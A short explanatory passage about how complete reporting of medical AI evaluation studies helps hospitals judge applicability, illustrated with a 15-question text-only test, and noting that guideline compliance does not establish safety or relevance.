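A complete report helps a hospital decide whether a study's result applies to its own intended use. For a test of 15 typed questions, for example, the report would show that the test included no images and that the questions came from doctors instead of patients. But following a reporting guideline doesn't make a model safe or a study relevant, and even a perfect description of that test would provide no evidence about photographs.
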